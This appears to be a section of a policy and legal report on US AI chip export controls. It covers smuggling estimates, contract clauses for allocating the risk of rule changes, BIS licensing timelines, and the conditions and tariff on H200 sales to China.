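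Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling is discovered. Suppose 150,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged diversions reached China. The true total would be about 190,000 if those were 80% of it, but 1.5 million if they were 10%. Epoch AI uses 25% as its middle value, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but the evidence isn't enough to establish which figure is right.

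Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the alleged total of 282,000. If Nvidia found all of Megaspeed's missing chips, the alleged total would fall to about 171,000. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of those chips reached China.

Other estimates cover different years or count chips instead of computing power:

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
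|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The first comes from Grunewald and Tim Fist at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk's analyst projected their 2024 estimate through 2025.

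Epoch AI's chip count is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's, and its estimate of computing power is 47% higher because it also assumes that more of the chips were new Blackwells. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method, so the three estimates are not independent and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Counts based on individual documents are far lower. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. It also found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought. C4ADS counted only chips that the records mention explicitly, and considers its figures almost certainly too low.

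At the other extreme, Grunewald cites The Information's report that Alice Huang helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be more than half of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips. The claim comes from two people who know her, and it's unclear how many of those chips Megaspeed had bought. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely together make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

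### Nvidia's position on smuggling

In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He later said Nvidia had repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world and found none. In his opening statement to House committees on December 1, 2026, which CBS News published, he acknowledged having seen reports of smuggling but said Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or would do so.

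Accounts differ on what Huang conceded that day. Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang now accepts that some Nvidia chips went to China, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Мін'юст США запросив допомоги у Nvidia у розслідуванні можливої контрабанди чипів*. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* reports that, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang refused to answer when members asked whether he stood by his earlier denials. Dan Traficonte, a specialist in US–China technology competition at Northeastern University, told CBS News that a customer could have evaded Nvidia's checks even if the company had done everything in its power.

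That is possible, and it would matter to how regulators judge Nvidia. But the legal test goes beyond what a seller believed, because the EAR also counts awareness of a high probability of diversion as knowledge. A company that wants to rely on its good faith needs a dated record of each red flag it noticed, what it asked the customer, and why the answer justified shipping.

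## Writing the contract so that it survives a rule change

A contract can specify who has to apply for a license, who may stop performing and who pays if the remaining chips never arrive, but it can't make a forbidden shipment lawful. If it leaves these points open, a court will settle them under general rules that weren't written for three-year chip orders.

Most chip supply agreements are secret, but companies that sell shares to the American public must file important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, has filed two, a *Master Services Agreement* with Meta signed in December 2023 and another with OpenAI signed in May 2025. Cerebras' *Master Services Agreement* (2023) covers services that Cerebras, a California chipmaker, sells to an American subsidiary of G42.

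All three contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an outside event stops it from performing. They place the risk differently.

| | CoreWeave and Meta | CoreWeave and OpenAI | Cerebras and G42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the force majeure clause | CoreWeave only | Either party | Either party |
| When the customer stops paying for services it doesn't receive | After a set period | At once | At once |
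| Customer's right to leave under that clause | After a set period, with a refund of prepaid fees | After 30 days, with a refund of unused prepaid fees | None |
| Governing law | New York | New York | England and Wales |

Under the Meta agreement, the customer could end up paying temporarily for chips that a government order had switched off. OpenAI negotiated better terms. None of the three was written with the remote access rule in mind, so they are more useful as examples of how companies divide risk than as models for the wording a chip exporter needs now.

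### A license as a condition of delivery

Sellers want the contract to say that they do not have to deliver until every required license is in force. Buyers can accept this if the seller must make a real effort to get the licenses and the wait has an end date.

Careless wording can turn the condition into a guarantee. In *Peter Cassidy Seed v Osuustukkukauppa*, an English case from 1957, a Finnish company sold ants' eggs for delivery as soon as it received an export license. It never got one, and the court held it liable because it had in effect promised to obtain the license.

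Cerebras took on a similar risk by promising to maintain "at its own cost, all consents, licences and permissions" that it needed to perform. If BIS refused a license, Cerebras would rely on the force majeure clause and G42 would rely on this promise. When the G42 group is the seller through its cloud company, Core42, the terms instead require the customer to "obtain and maintain all necessary licences and consents."

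A license condition should settle:

- which governments' permits count, since "US export license" would leave out a Taiwanese or Malaysian permit
- who applies and pays, and how soon the buyer must supply its ownership records
- what happens if the license covers fewer chips or adds conditions that the buyer can't meet
- the date after which either party can cancel the affected deliveries

The delivery term also determines who handles export clearance, which is the buyer under "Ex Works" and the seller under the other ten standard trade terms. An Ex Works seller could argue that it fulfilled its obligation by making the chips available at its factory, and that the buyer therefore owes the price even if it can't export them.

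### Compliance warranties and notice of new owners

A compliance warranty is a promise that a party obeys certain laws and isn't on certain lists. Sellers favor it because a false warranty gives them a claim for damages and often a right to terminate. It doesn't protect a seller from BIS if a red flag was visible to the seller, and the seller can't collect damages from a shell company with no assets.

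In a long agreement, the compliance warranty has to stay true after signing. In its agreement with CoreWeave, OpenAI "continuously represents and warrants" its compliance, so a sanctions violation in the third year would breach the agreement. Resellers also have buyers of Nvidia chips sign separate certificates, such as xByte Technologies' *Export Compliance Certification & End-Use Statement* (2026). A seller should collect one for each delivery.

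The scope of the warranty matters as much as its timing. OpenAI's and Meta's warranties focus on Treasury Department sanctions. CoreWeave's standard terms for its ARENA service also cover "export, and re-export control laws." Cerebras warrants that no transaction under its agreement will violate US export controls, and names the EAR and the Entity List. Under that agreement, a reference to any law includes later amendments, which avoids an argument over whether the parties meant the 2023 rules. But none of these warranties covers where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, which can determine whether an advanced chip needs a license.

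An ownership-change clause fills that gap by requiring the customer to report new owners. Sellers want notice before a takeover closes, but customers resist because takeover talks are confidential. For US chip controls, the seller needs to know about ownership changes at the customer, but contracts often require the seller to report its own changes instead. Cerebras, for example, has to tell G42 about a change of control at Cerebras.

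Definitions can also let an unscreened company into the deal:

- The OpenAI agreement defines control as more than 50% of the votes. The Affiliates Rule would apply at exactly 50%.
- Both CoreWeave agreements let the customer's affiliates place orders and become parties.
- The G42 agreement treats as part of the "G42 Group" any company that G42 says belongs to it.

A chip seller should make each addition conditional on its own screening. Crowell & Moring advises companies to update their contracts and ownership checks before the Affiliates Rule's suspension ends.

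### Limits on resale, audits and duties for tenants

Sellers usually forbid customers to resell or reexport the chips without consent, but customers want to be free to sell old equipment and move it between their own sites. The contractual restriction binds only the customer, so the seller generally can't enforce it against whoever buys the chips next.

If a contract's only remedy for diversion is canceling the next delivery, it may not deter a dishonest customer. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* reports that a rack of Nvidia B300s sold for about $600,000 internationally and about $2.8 million in China in October 2026. A customer that diverted one rack could therefore gain about $2.2 million, which may be more than it would lose from the canceled delivery.

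Audit rights let the seller check the customer's compliance. According to The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*, Nvidia's staff now visit customers' data centers and verify their contracts. Customers dislike these visits because their own tenants expect secrecy. The audit rights in the G42 agreement let regulators inspect the premises and records of the seller, Cerebras.

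Cloud contracts can stop the provider from finding out what it needs to know. Under its agreement with OpenAI, CoreWeave has "no obligation (or right)" to examine customer data for legal compliance. CoreWeave may measure capacity use, which would help it calculate aggregate TPP but wouldn't show whether a tenant was training a model for someone else. The agreement also permits disclosure of confidential information when the law requires it, but that may not cover answering a supplier's questionnaire about tenants' owners or reporting voluntarily to BIS, so the contract should expressly allow both.

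The customer must pass the same duties down to its tenants, who must pass them to anyone they serve. According to ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, which summarizes a Financial Times report, Tencent used chips near Osaka belonging to Datasection, a Japanese data center company, through a Tokyo intermediary called NowNaw. A clause that made Datasection identify only its direct customer would have revealed NowNaw but not Tencent. The supplier should require the name and ultimate parent of every company that uses the computing power, along with the tenant's written acceptance of the notice that the remote access rule requires.

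### Suspension and changes in the law

A supplier that suspects a violation needs to stop before it has proof, because the EAR forbid it to continue once it has knowledge. But the customer fears the supplier will use a vague suspicion to escape a bad bargain.

CoreWeave's agreements with Meta and OpenAI give it very different rights to suspend service. It can suspend Meta's service in its "sole discretion" for certain reasons, including a government order. It can suspend OpenAI's for legal reasons only on a court or law enforcement order or "a legally binding demand from a regulatory agency." A new rule that applies to every exporter isn't clearly a demand to CoreWeave, so CoreWeave might have to rely on the force majeure clause. The OpenAI agreement also bars CoreWeave from terminating for unlawful use of the service by OpenAI. CoreWeave can only claim an indemnity, which would be a poor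 remedy for an exporter that has to stop supplying.

The terms of ARCHER2, a British supercomputer, let either party terminate at once if it "reasonably apprehends" that continuing would break export control law. That test suits a supplier much better, but it is harsh on a customer with a large deposit. A compromise is to allow suspension on reasonable suspicion, limit it to the affected chips, and require the supplier to explain the suspicion and resolve it within a fixed time.

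Force majeure clauses cover events that stop performance. A change-in-law clause can also cover rules that make performance slower or more expensive. For example, the H200 policy lets Nvidia sell to China if the US government receives a 25% fee. If a similar fee applied to a later $80 million delivery, someone would owe another $20 million, but the seller could still deliver, so force majeure probably wouldn't help. Sellers want to add such costs to the price, and buyers want a fixed price or a right to terminate. Neither CoreWeave agreement has a separate change-in-law clause in its main text.

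The definition of a change decides whether the clause works. One that covers only "new laws" could miss the events that most often affect chip sellers:

- the end of a suspension, as when the Affiliates Rule returns
- an addition to the Entity List
- an is-informed letter to the seller or its supplier
- guidance in which BIS says the law always had a certain meaning
- a new condition in an existing license, or a refusal to renew it

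### Substitute products

A substitution clause lets the seller deliver a different chip if it can't deliver the one the buyer ordered. Sellers like to choose the substitute themselves. CoreWeave can make "like-kind" substitutions for OpenAI, but not if they delay delivery, reduce performance or change the technical specifications without OpenAI's consent.

A substitute chip often falls outside a new export rule because it is less powerful. The substitution clause should therefore set a minimum performance and a price formula. If a $40,000 chip has a total processing performance (TPP) of 16,000 and its substitute has 12,000, a price based only on TPP would be $30,000. A buyer that cares more about memory bandwidth should base the price on that instead.

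Substitution works best when a rule concerns a particular chip and won't help much when it concerns the destination or the customer. Since November 2026, for example, a Malaysian operator's supplier has needed a license for both the H200 and the B200. It may be more useful to let the buyer move the delivery to its data center in Japan, provided the buyer has no restricted parent or tenant there.

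### Deposits, take-or-pay and termination

Sellers want to keep deposits because they order parts long before delivery. GMI Cloud's terms make payments "not refundable nor creditable for any reason whatsoever," except for unused prepaid fees when the provider's willful misconduct directly causes the agreement to end early. Under these terms, a provider that stopped service to obey a new rule would presumably keep the money.

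In January 2026, Nvidia required Chinese customers to pay the full price of H200 chips upfront and allowed no cancellation, refund or change of configuration, according to Reuters' *Nvidia seeks full upfront payment for H200 AI chips from China clients*. It sometimes accepted insurance or collateral instead of cash. Nvidia could insist on these terms because demand was strong, with Chinese customers having ordered over 2 million chips at about $27,000 each. After losing billions on the H20, it made its customers carry the risk that Beijing would block the chips.

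A buyer with more bargaining power can tie payments to deliveries. Cerebras' *Purchase Order # 2023-0001* (2023) splits G42's computers into batches and bases the invoices on the number of units G42 has accepted. The order also lets Cerebras deliver ahead of schedule. Early delivery could be valuable if the parties expect a rule to tighten, but the buyer then needs space and power sooner.

A promised refund still depends on the seller having the money. The buyer can ask for a standby letter of credit, under which a bank pays if the seller doesn't, or put the deposit in escrow with an independent party.

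A take-or-pay clause makes a customer pay for a minimum quantity whether or not the customer uses it. Lenders favor these clauses because they make the seller's income predictable. The customer needs relief both for quantities that the law stops the seller from delivering and for quantities that it stops the customer from using. These cases are different because a data center may lawfully receive chips that it can no longer rent to the tenant it bought them for.

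A supplier, rather than the customer, can take the risk that the operator will have to give up a restricted tenant. Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) describes an agreement under which Nvidia must, through 2032, buy capacity that CoreWeave's customers don't use. A guarantee like this protects the operator's income if it loses the tenant.

A termination clause fails if it specifies who may terminate but not what the parties then owe each other. Under the Meta agreement, if CoreWeave terminates because of Meta's breach, Meta owes all the remaining fees, less what CoreWeave earns by selling or rerouting the servers. Cerebras can terminate over G42's legal violations only if it proves that a material violation was the primary cause of serious harm to its performance or of official action against it. Proving this would be slow for an exporter.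 The OpenAI agreement requires CoreWeave to continue service for a time after termination, so a similar clause in an export contract needs an exception for service that has become unlawful.

### When the contract is silent in the United States

Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, can excuse a seller of goods when performance becomes "impracticable." The seller has to show that:

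- an event occurred that both parties had assumed would not, or it was complying in good faith with a government regulation or order
- this made delivery impracticable, and not just less profitable
- it hadn't agreed to take a greater risk
- it notified the buyer promptly

A new license requirement alone may not excuse the seller from delivering, because the seller can still apply for a license. The seller has a much stronger case once BIS denies the application or leaves it pending well past the delivery date.

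If the seller can still supply part of its orders, section 2-615 requires it to divide what it has fairly among its customers. For example, if it has orders for 20,000 chips but parts for only 10,000, a customer that ordered 2,000 might get 1,000. The seller can't divide licenses this way, because it can't ship to one customer under a license that BIS issued for another. Section 2-616 lets the buyer cancel the affected deliveries or accept its share. If a missing delivery substantially impairs the value of the whole contract, the buyer can cancel the rest too.

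These sections cover goods, so a state's general contract law would usually govern a cloud contract. New York's law is strict. In *Kel Kim v. Central Markets* (1987), New York's highest court refused to excuse a roller-skating rink operator that could no longer get the liability insurance its lease required. The court said impossibility must come from an event that the parties could not have foreseen or guarded against in the contract.

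Section 2-615 may not apply to an international sale. If a California company sells servers to a Singapore company under a contract governed by "New York law," the United Nations sales convention normally applies unless the contract excludes it, because both countries have joined. Article 79 of the convention excuses a party from damages if it fails to perform because of an obstacle that it couldn't reasonably have been expected to take into account when it signed.

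### English law and *RTI v MUR Shipping*

English law has no general doctrine of force majeure, so a party can rely on it only if the contract has a force majeure clause. Without one, the party has to prove frustration, meaning that an event made performance impossible, illegal or radically different from what the parties agreed. Courts rarely find that a contract has been frustrated. Frustration also ends the contract automatically, so it can't be used to pause deliveries for six months while BIS considers an application.

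English courts generally won't enforce an obligation that is illegal in the country where a party must perform it. But if a contract requires the seller to ship from Taiwan and deliver in Malaysia, a US license requirement doesn't by itself make the delivery illegal in either place. A contract under English law should therefore name US export controls.

The UK Supreme Court's decision in *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024) shows how much exact wording can matter. In 2016 the shipping company MUR agreed to carry RTI's bauxite from Guinea to Ukraine over two years, for payment in US dollars. In April 2018 the United States sanctioned RTI's parent company. MUR stopped providing ships, arguing that the sanctions would obstruct dollar payments. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover any extra cost.

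The force majeure clause applied only to events that the affected party couldn't overcome with "reasonable endeavours." RTI argued that accepting euros would have been reasonable and would have solved the problem. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously sided with MUR. It held that reasonable endeavours don't require a party to accept performance that the contract didn't promise, unless the contract clearly provides for it.

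Suppose a seller has promised B200s to a Malaysian data center and BIS refuses a license. The buyer offers to take the chips in Japan instead, where it has a suitable site and no license is needed. Under *RTI*, the seller could probably refuse and still rely on force majeure. The buyer also wouldn't have to accept a weaker chip. If the parties want to allow for a different site or a weaker chip, they have to write that into the contract.

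### Why foreseeable changes weaken these defenses

The United States made 12 main changes to its chip controls between October 2022 and November 2026. A seller that signs a three-year agreement now can hardly claim it assumed the rules would stay the same.

Under the official comments on section 2-615, a seller is not excused by an event "sufficiently foreshadowed at the time of contracting" to be an ordinary business risk. Government action can excuse the seller only if it falls outside the risk the seller assumed. In *The Sea Angel* (2007), the English Court of Appeal treated foreseeability as a matter of degree, so the more foreseeable an event was, the harder it is to prove frustration.

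The defense is weakest for changes with a known date, such as the end of the Affiliates Rule's suspension in January 2027. If a seller signs in December 2026 and promises a February delivery to a company that is half owned by a listed party, a court would probably conclude that the seller accepted the risk.

A seller could reasonably argue that it expected more controls in general but didn't expect Brazil to need a license in November 2026. In *Transatlantic Financing v. United States* (1966), a federal appeals court said that foreseeing a risk doesn't necessarily show who agreed to bear it. But the seller would have to win this argument in court, perhaps years later, when one sentence in the contract could have avoided the dispute.

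A force majeure clause can fail to cover a rule change that the parties could have foreseen. The OpenAI agreement lists "government actions or restrictions" and then "any other similar unforeseeable event." The word "other" suggests that the listed events must be unforeseeable too. A chip contract should say that its export control clauses apply whether or not the parties could have foreseen the change.

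### Who loses what in a $960 million order

Suppose a seller agrees to deliver 24,000 accelerators at $40,000 each, in 12 quarterly lots of 2,000. The total price is $960 million, or $80 million per lot. The buyer pays a 20% deposit of $192 million at signing, and the seller credits $16 million of it to each lot.

In month 14, a new rule requires a license, which the government later refuses. By then the seller has delivered four lots worth $320 million. Eight lots worth $640 million are outstanding, and the seller still holds $128 million of the deposit.

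Both parties have also spent money because they expected the other eight lots to ship. Assume that the seller loses $60 million on parts and factory capacity after reselling what it can, and that the buyer loses $90 million on a building and power supply it can't use. Together they lose $150 million, and the contract only determines how they split that loss.

- **Seller-friendly:** The seller keeps the deposit and owes nothing.
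- **Buyer-friendly:** The seller returns the deposit and pays for the buyer's wasted building costs.
- **Shared, chip costs only:** The parties split the seller's $60 million equally, and the buyer bears its own building costs.
- **Shared, all costs:** The parties split the whole $150 million equally.

| Contract | Seller pays buyer, $ million | Seller's result, $ million | Buyer's result, $ million |
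|---|---|---|---|
| Seller-friendly | 0 | +68 | −218 |
| Buyer-friendly | 218 | −150 | 0 |
| Shared, chip costs only | 98 | −30 | −120 |
| Shared, all costs | 143 | −75 | −75 |
| Silent, and section 2-615 excuses the seller | 128 | −60 | −90 |

These figures leave out the profit each party hoped to make on the last eight lots. Under the seller-friendly contract, the deposit more than covers the seller's wasted costs. The buyer could do even worse under a strict take-or-pay clause, which could require it to pay another $512 million for the undelivered chips, though a court might refuse to enforce that when the seller had nothing it could lawfully deliver.

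A clause that shares only the chip costs leaves the buyer with 80% of the loss. A buyer that is putting up a new building should ask to include the building costs as well. The seller will want a cap, since it doesn't control what the buyer spends.

The last row assumes that the defense succeeds and the buyer gets its deposit back. If the defense fails, the seller is in breach and could owe damages as well. If the contract were frustrated under English law, the Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943 would allow, but not require, the court to let the seller keep up to $60 million for its expenses. In *Gamerco v ICM/Fair Warning* (1995), the authorities had closed a Madrid stadium before a Guns N' Roses concert. The court allowed the band's side nothing for its expenses and made it return the promoter's whole $412,500 advance.

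The parties can also reduce the amount in dispute from the start. If the buyer paid a rolling deposit of 20% on only the next two lots, the seller would hold $32 million in month 14 instead of $128 million. The seller would then need another way to cover the cost of parts it orders further ahead, such as a fixed cancellation fee that falls with each delivery.

### How Oracle canceled Tencent's lease before the rule existed

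Government pressure can end a long agreement even when no law forbids the deal. Around the start of October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Tencent had a five-year lease with Oracle, worth about $7 billion, for about 100,000 advanced AI chips in several Southeast Asian data centers. On November 4, the newspaper reported that Oracle had canceled the lease after US officials raised concerns, according to Reuters' *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026). Officials from Guangdong, where Tencent is based, had also asked Tencent to support Chinese chips.

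Reuters couldn't immediately verify the cancellation, and Oracle, Tencent and the White House didn't respond to its questions. Bloomberg's *Oracle scraps US$7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent, FT Says* attributes the account of the officials' approach to two people familiar with the matter.

Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026) notes that such leases were not prohibited at the time. BIS filed the remote access rule on November 16, 12 days after the cancellation was reported. Even if every chip had been an H100, Tencent would have had about 1.6 billion TPP, more than 130 times the rule's threshold, so the lease would soon have needed a license anyway.

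The lease included an upfront payment of about 30%, or $2.1 billion, according to Infobae. The reports don't establish whether Tencent had paid it or got it back. Even a refund might not cover Tencent's whole loss. Infobae cites a calculation that the lease cost about $1.60 per chip per hour, compared with an estimated $2.35 for an H100 on a one-year contract. Renting 100,000 chips for five years at the higher price would cost about $10.3 billion, or $3.3 billion more than the lease. This comparison is rough because nobody has disclosed which chips the lease covered.

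Many of the clauses above wouldn't clearly cover an official's private objection. Such an objection isn't a change in law or a legally binding demand, and a supplier can't reasonably fear breaking a rule that doesn't exist yet. A force majeure clause that lists "government actions" might be broad enough to cover it.

An American case, *Harriscom Svenska v. Harris* (1993), gives suppliers some support. A federal appeals court excused an American radio maker that had stopped selling spare parts for Iran under government pressure. The court didn't regard the company's agreement with the government as a voluntary choice. But in that case the government had made clear that it would stop the sales. Oracle's contract and the officials' exact words are not public, so it is unclear how closely Oracle's situation compares.

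A customer that accepts a clause covering official pressure should ask for evidence of that pressure, such as a written objection from a named agency or a senior officer's signed account of the meeting. It should also get its prepaid money back if the supplier invokes the clause. Otherwise a supplier could cite a mild expression of concern to leave a cheap lease when prices rise.

Datasection had planned for such a change. According to ServerNews, it can end its agreements if the United States changes its rules on China again, and it expected to find new customers easily, with perhaps a week's interruption at worst. It had bought 5,000 B200s for the site near Osaka, which together have about 180 million TPP, or 15 times the threshold. If Tencent still uses them, Datasection needs a license by February 17, 2027, or it will have to find other customers for them.

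### Nvidia's 51% instruction

A supplier can also tighten its terms without any new law. On November 3, 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. The requirement applies to future contracts, not existing ones, according to five people cited in Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

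TechRadar reports that sales representatives and regional teams had passed on the instruction verbally since the summer and that it applied worldwide. It doesn't appear in any official document, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. A Singapore cloud provider told the Financial Times that strict enforcement would hurt its business.

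Because the instruction was oral, it is unclear what the 51% measures. The reports variously refer to services, capacity and revenue, and an operator could meet the threshold on one measure but miss it on another. Suppose an operator with 10,000 chips rents 4,800 to Chinese companies at $3.00 an hour and 5,200 to others at $2.50. Non-Chinese customers use 52% of the capacity but provide only 47% of the revenue.

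It is also unclear what counts as a future contract. Under a framework agreement, a buyer may place a separate order every quarter, and Nvidia could treat each one as a new contract. The Cerebras agreement avoids a similar argument by making each statement of work part of the main agreement rather than a separate contract. An operator with years of orders ahead should ask for the same wording. It should also get the 51% test in writing, including the measure, the period and the consequence of missing it.

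Meeting Nvidia's requirement wouldn't satisfy the remote access rule. An operator with 10,000 H200s could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies and stay within the 51% limit, but those chips have about 78 million TPP, more than six times the rule's threshold. The operator's tenant contracts therefore need to let it reduce tenants' capacity to comply with either the requirement or the rule, and to specify how much notice each tenant gets and which fees stop.

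## Obtaining licenses and scheduling deliveries around them

A contract can settle who bears the loss if a license is never granted, but someone still has to apply for the license, and the delivery dates have to allow for the wait. Deliveries may be delayed even after the license is granted. Nvidia held US licenses to sell H200s in China for months before more than a handful of chips arrived.

### How an application moves through the government

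For exports from the United States, the exporter applies through BIS's online system and becomes the licensee. *Part 750* of the EAR, which covers license applications, makes the licensee responsible for using the license properly. For a reexport, a US agent can apply on behalf of a foreign company, and both are then responsible.

BIS can refer the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. If a department gives no reasoned recommendation within 30 days, BIS treats the department as having no objection. If the agencies disagree, the application goes to a series of more senior committees.

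| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it | 9 | 9 |
| Other agencies make recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| The Operating Committee's chair settles any disagreement | 14 | 53 |
| An agency can appeal | 5 | 58 |
| The Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| An agency can appeal | 5 | 74 |
| The Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
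| An agency can appeal to the president | 5 | 90 |

BIS must resolve an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but that limit excludes time spent waiting for the applicant's answers, checking a foreign customer or seeking assurances from another government. An application can therefore take much longer than 90 days. If BIS returns an application because important facts are missing, the 90 days start over when the exporter resubmits it. Attaching the customer's ownership records and data center details from the start can help avoid this delay.

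BIS judges most applications under one of three policies. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the license unless it finds a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, it starts with no expectation either way. Under a presumption of denial, it usually refuses, and exceptions have become rare. According to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*, the agency granted only 16 new licenses for companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025, all for unusual situations such as closing down operations in sanctioned countries. The Biden administration granted more than 2,100 over its term.

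### What a license covers

A license covers only the items, parties and uses in the application, and it limits both the number of chips and their total value. The seller can exceed the licensed value by up to 10% but not the quantity. Suppose BIS licenses 5,000 chips at $40,000 each, or $200 million in total. If the price rises to $48,000, the seller reaches the $220 million ceiling after 4,583 chips and needs a replacement license for the other 417.

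Licenses generally last four years, though BIS can set a shorter period and usually grants a longer one for a multi-year project. But under eCFR's *General instructions for license applications*, a continuing need for spare parts won't normally justify an extension.

While the license is valid, the licensee must immediately report any important change in the facts, even if it has already shipped everything. If another company buys the customer, the seller should apply for a new license. BIS can revoke a license without notice and order a shipment already at sea to turn back.

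### How long licenses take

BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took an average of 62 days each, according to its annual report. The average was 60 days in 2024 and 38 in fiscal 2023, when BIS handled nearly 38,000 applications. A 43-day government shutdown slowed reviews in late 2025.

Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026) cites industry data showing an average license wait of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for chip exports to allies such as Japan and Canada. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed 31 exporters, most of them semiconductor companies, in early 2026. More than half reported average review times over 180 days, and only 22% reported averages within the 90-day limit. The median was 210 days for companies that named China as a main market and 135 days for the others.

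A later survey, which the US-China Business Council ran in July, found a similar backlog. Of the 31 companies that answered, two-thirds had license applications that had been pending for at least three months, and 31% had some pending for one to two years (Zheng 2026, *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*).

Both surveys were small and went out through business groups that want faster licensing, so companies with bad experiences were probably more likely to reply. But BIS's average can also mislead a chip seller, because it mixes AI chips with much simpler exports and counts only the applications BIS has processed. If BIS decides 90 applications in 40 days each and leaves another ten undecided for a year, its average is still 40 days.

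In WYSO's *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), one current and two former BIS employees said that the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, personally screens every application, a possible cause of licensing delays. Kate Koren, who left BIS in January and coauthored the CSIS survey, also blames staff turnover and uncertainty about the administration's China policy. If she is right, hiring more licensing officers would help only partly, because finished reviews would still wait for a decision from senior officials.

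### The conditions for selling H200s to China

The case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026 for H200-class chips applies only to exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants H200s for its data center in Malaysia, BIS still presumes that it will refuse. To get case-by-case review, BIS requires an applicant to meet these conditions:

| Subject | What the applicant must show |
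|---|---|
| Volume | Exports of the chip to China and Macau won't exceed 50% of the computing power of the same chip shipped to US customers for use in the United States |
| US supply | Exports won't delay any US customer's order for the company's advanced chips or take factory capacity from such customers |
| Testing | An independent US laboratory will test every shipment in the United States |
| Security | The customer screens its own users and physically protects the chips |
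| Remote users | The application names cloud users in China, Russia and six other countries, or with parents there |
| End use | No military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and no remote access for listed parties |

The volume cap applies to all Chinese buyers together, so each sale to Alibaba leaves fewer chips for Tencent. To export all of the nearly 900,000 chips the government had approved by the end of May 2026, Nvidia and AMD would need to have shipped at least 1.8 million of the same models to US customers. The cap rises only with US sales, and American buyers are moving to newer chips. A seller that promises H200s to China for three years could therefore reach the cap before delivering them all.

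The supply condition is even harder to meet if BIS reads it strictly. It covers delays to orders for any of the company's advanced chips, and Nvidia still can't meet demand. But the rule allows for "normal lead times," so an applicant has some room to argue that a long wait isn't a delay.

The laboratory can test a sample that it chooses from each batch. It must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the deal. If BIS disqualifies the laboratory, which it can do at any time, the exporter loses case-by-case review until it names another. An exporter with regular deliveries should therefore have a second laboratory ready.

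The conditions on remote users could be a serious burden for a Chinese cloud company, because most of its customers are in China and the application must list them. Cloud providers and their users also need BIS's agreement to share the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model trained on the chips with anyone not named in the license.

### How the 25% tariff works

The government collects its share of H200 sales through a tariff on imports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, so Nvidia has to bring whole shipments into the country, not just the samples for testing. A proclamation of January 14, 2026, put a 25% tariff on imports of such chips (Covington, 2026). Chips that help build up the US technology industry are exempt, which can include H200s for a data center in Texas but not those bound for Shanghai.

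President Trump had announced in December 2025 that the United States would receive 25% of these sales. A direct charge on exports would have been legally risky because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and ECRA bars BIS from charging fees for license applications. Sending the chips through the United States lets the government tax them as imports instead.

The tariff's legal basis is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, a national security law, according to JD Supra. The Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against many of Trump's other tariffs concerned a different law.

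The 25% tariff on a shipment of 2,000 H200s with a declared value of $27,000 each would be $13.5 million. It is based on the chips' value at import, which may differ from the price the Chinese customer pays. The importer owes the tariff before the chips leave for China, so a seller should ask for proof that China will admit them before bringing them to the United States for testing.

### Why the H200 licenses didn't produce a steady supply

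Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Nvidia planned to ship 40,000 to 80,000 chips from existing stock before the Lunar New Year. But in January 2026 the Chinese government reportedly told companies that it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as university research.

By May, Washington had licensed sales to about ten companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com. Two months later, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

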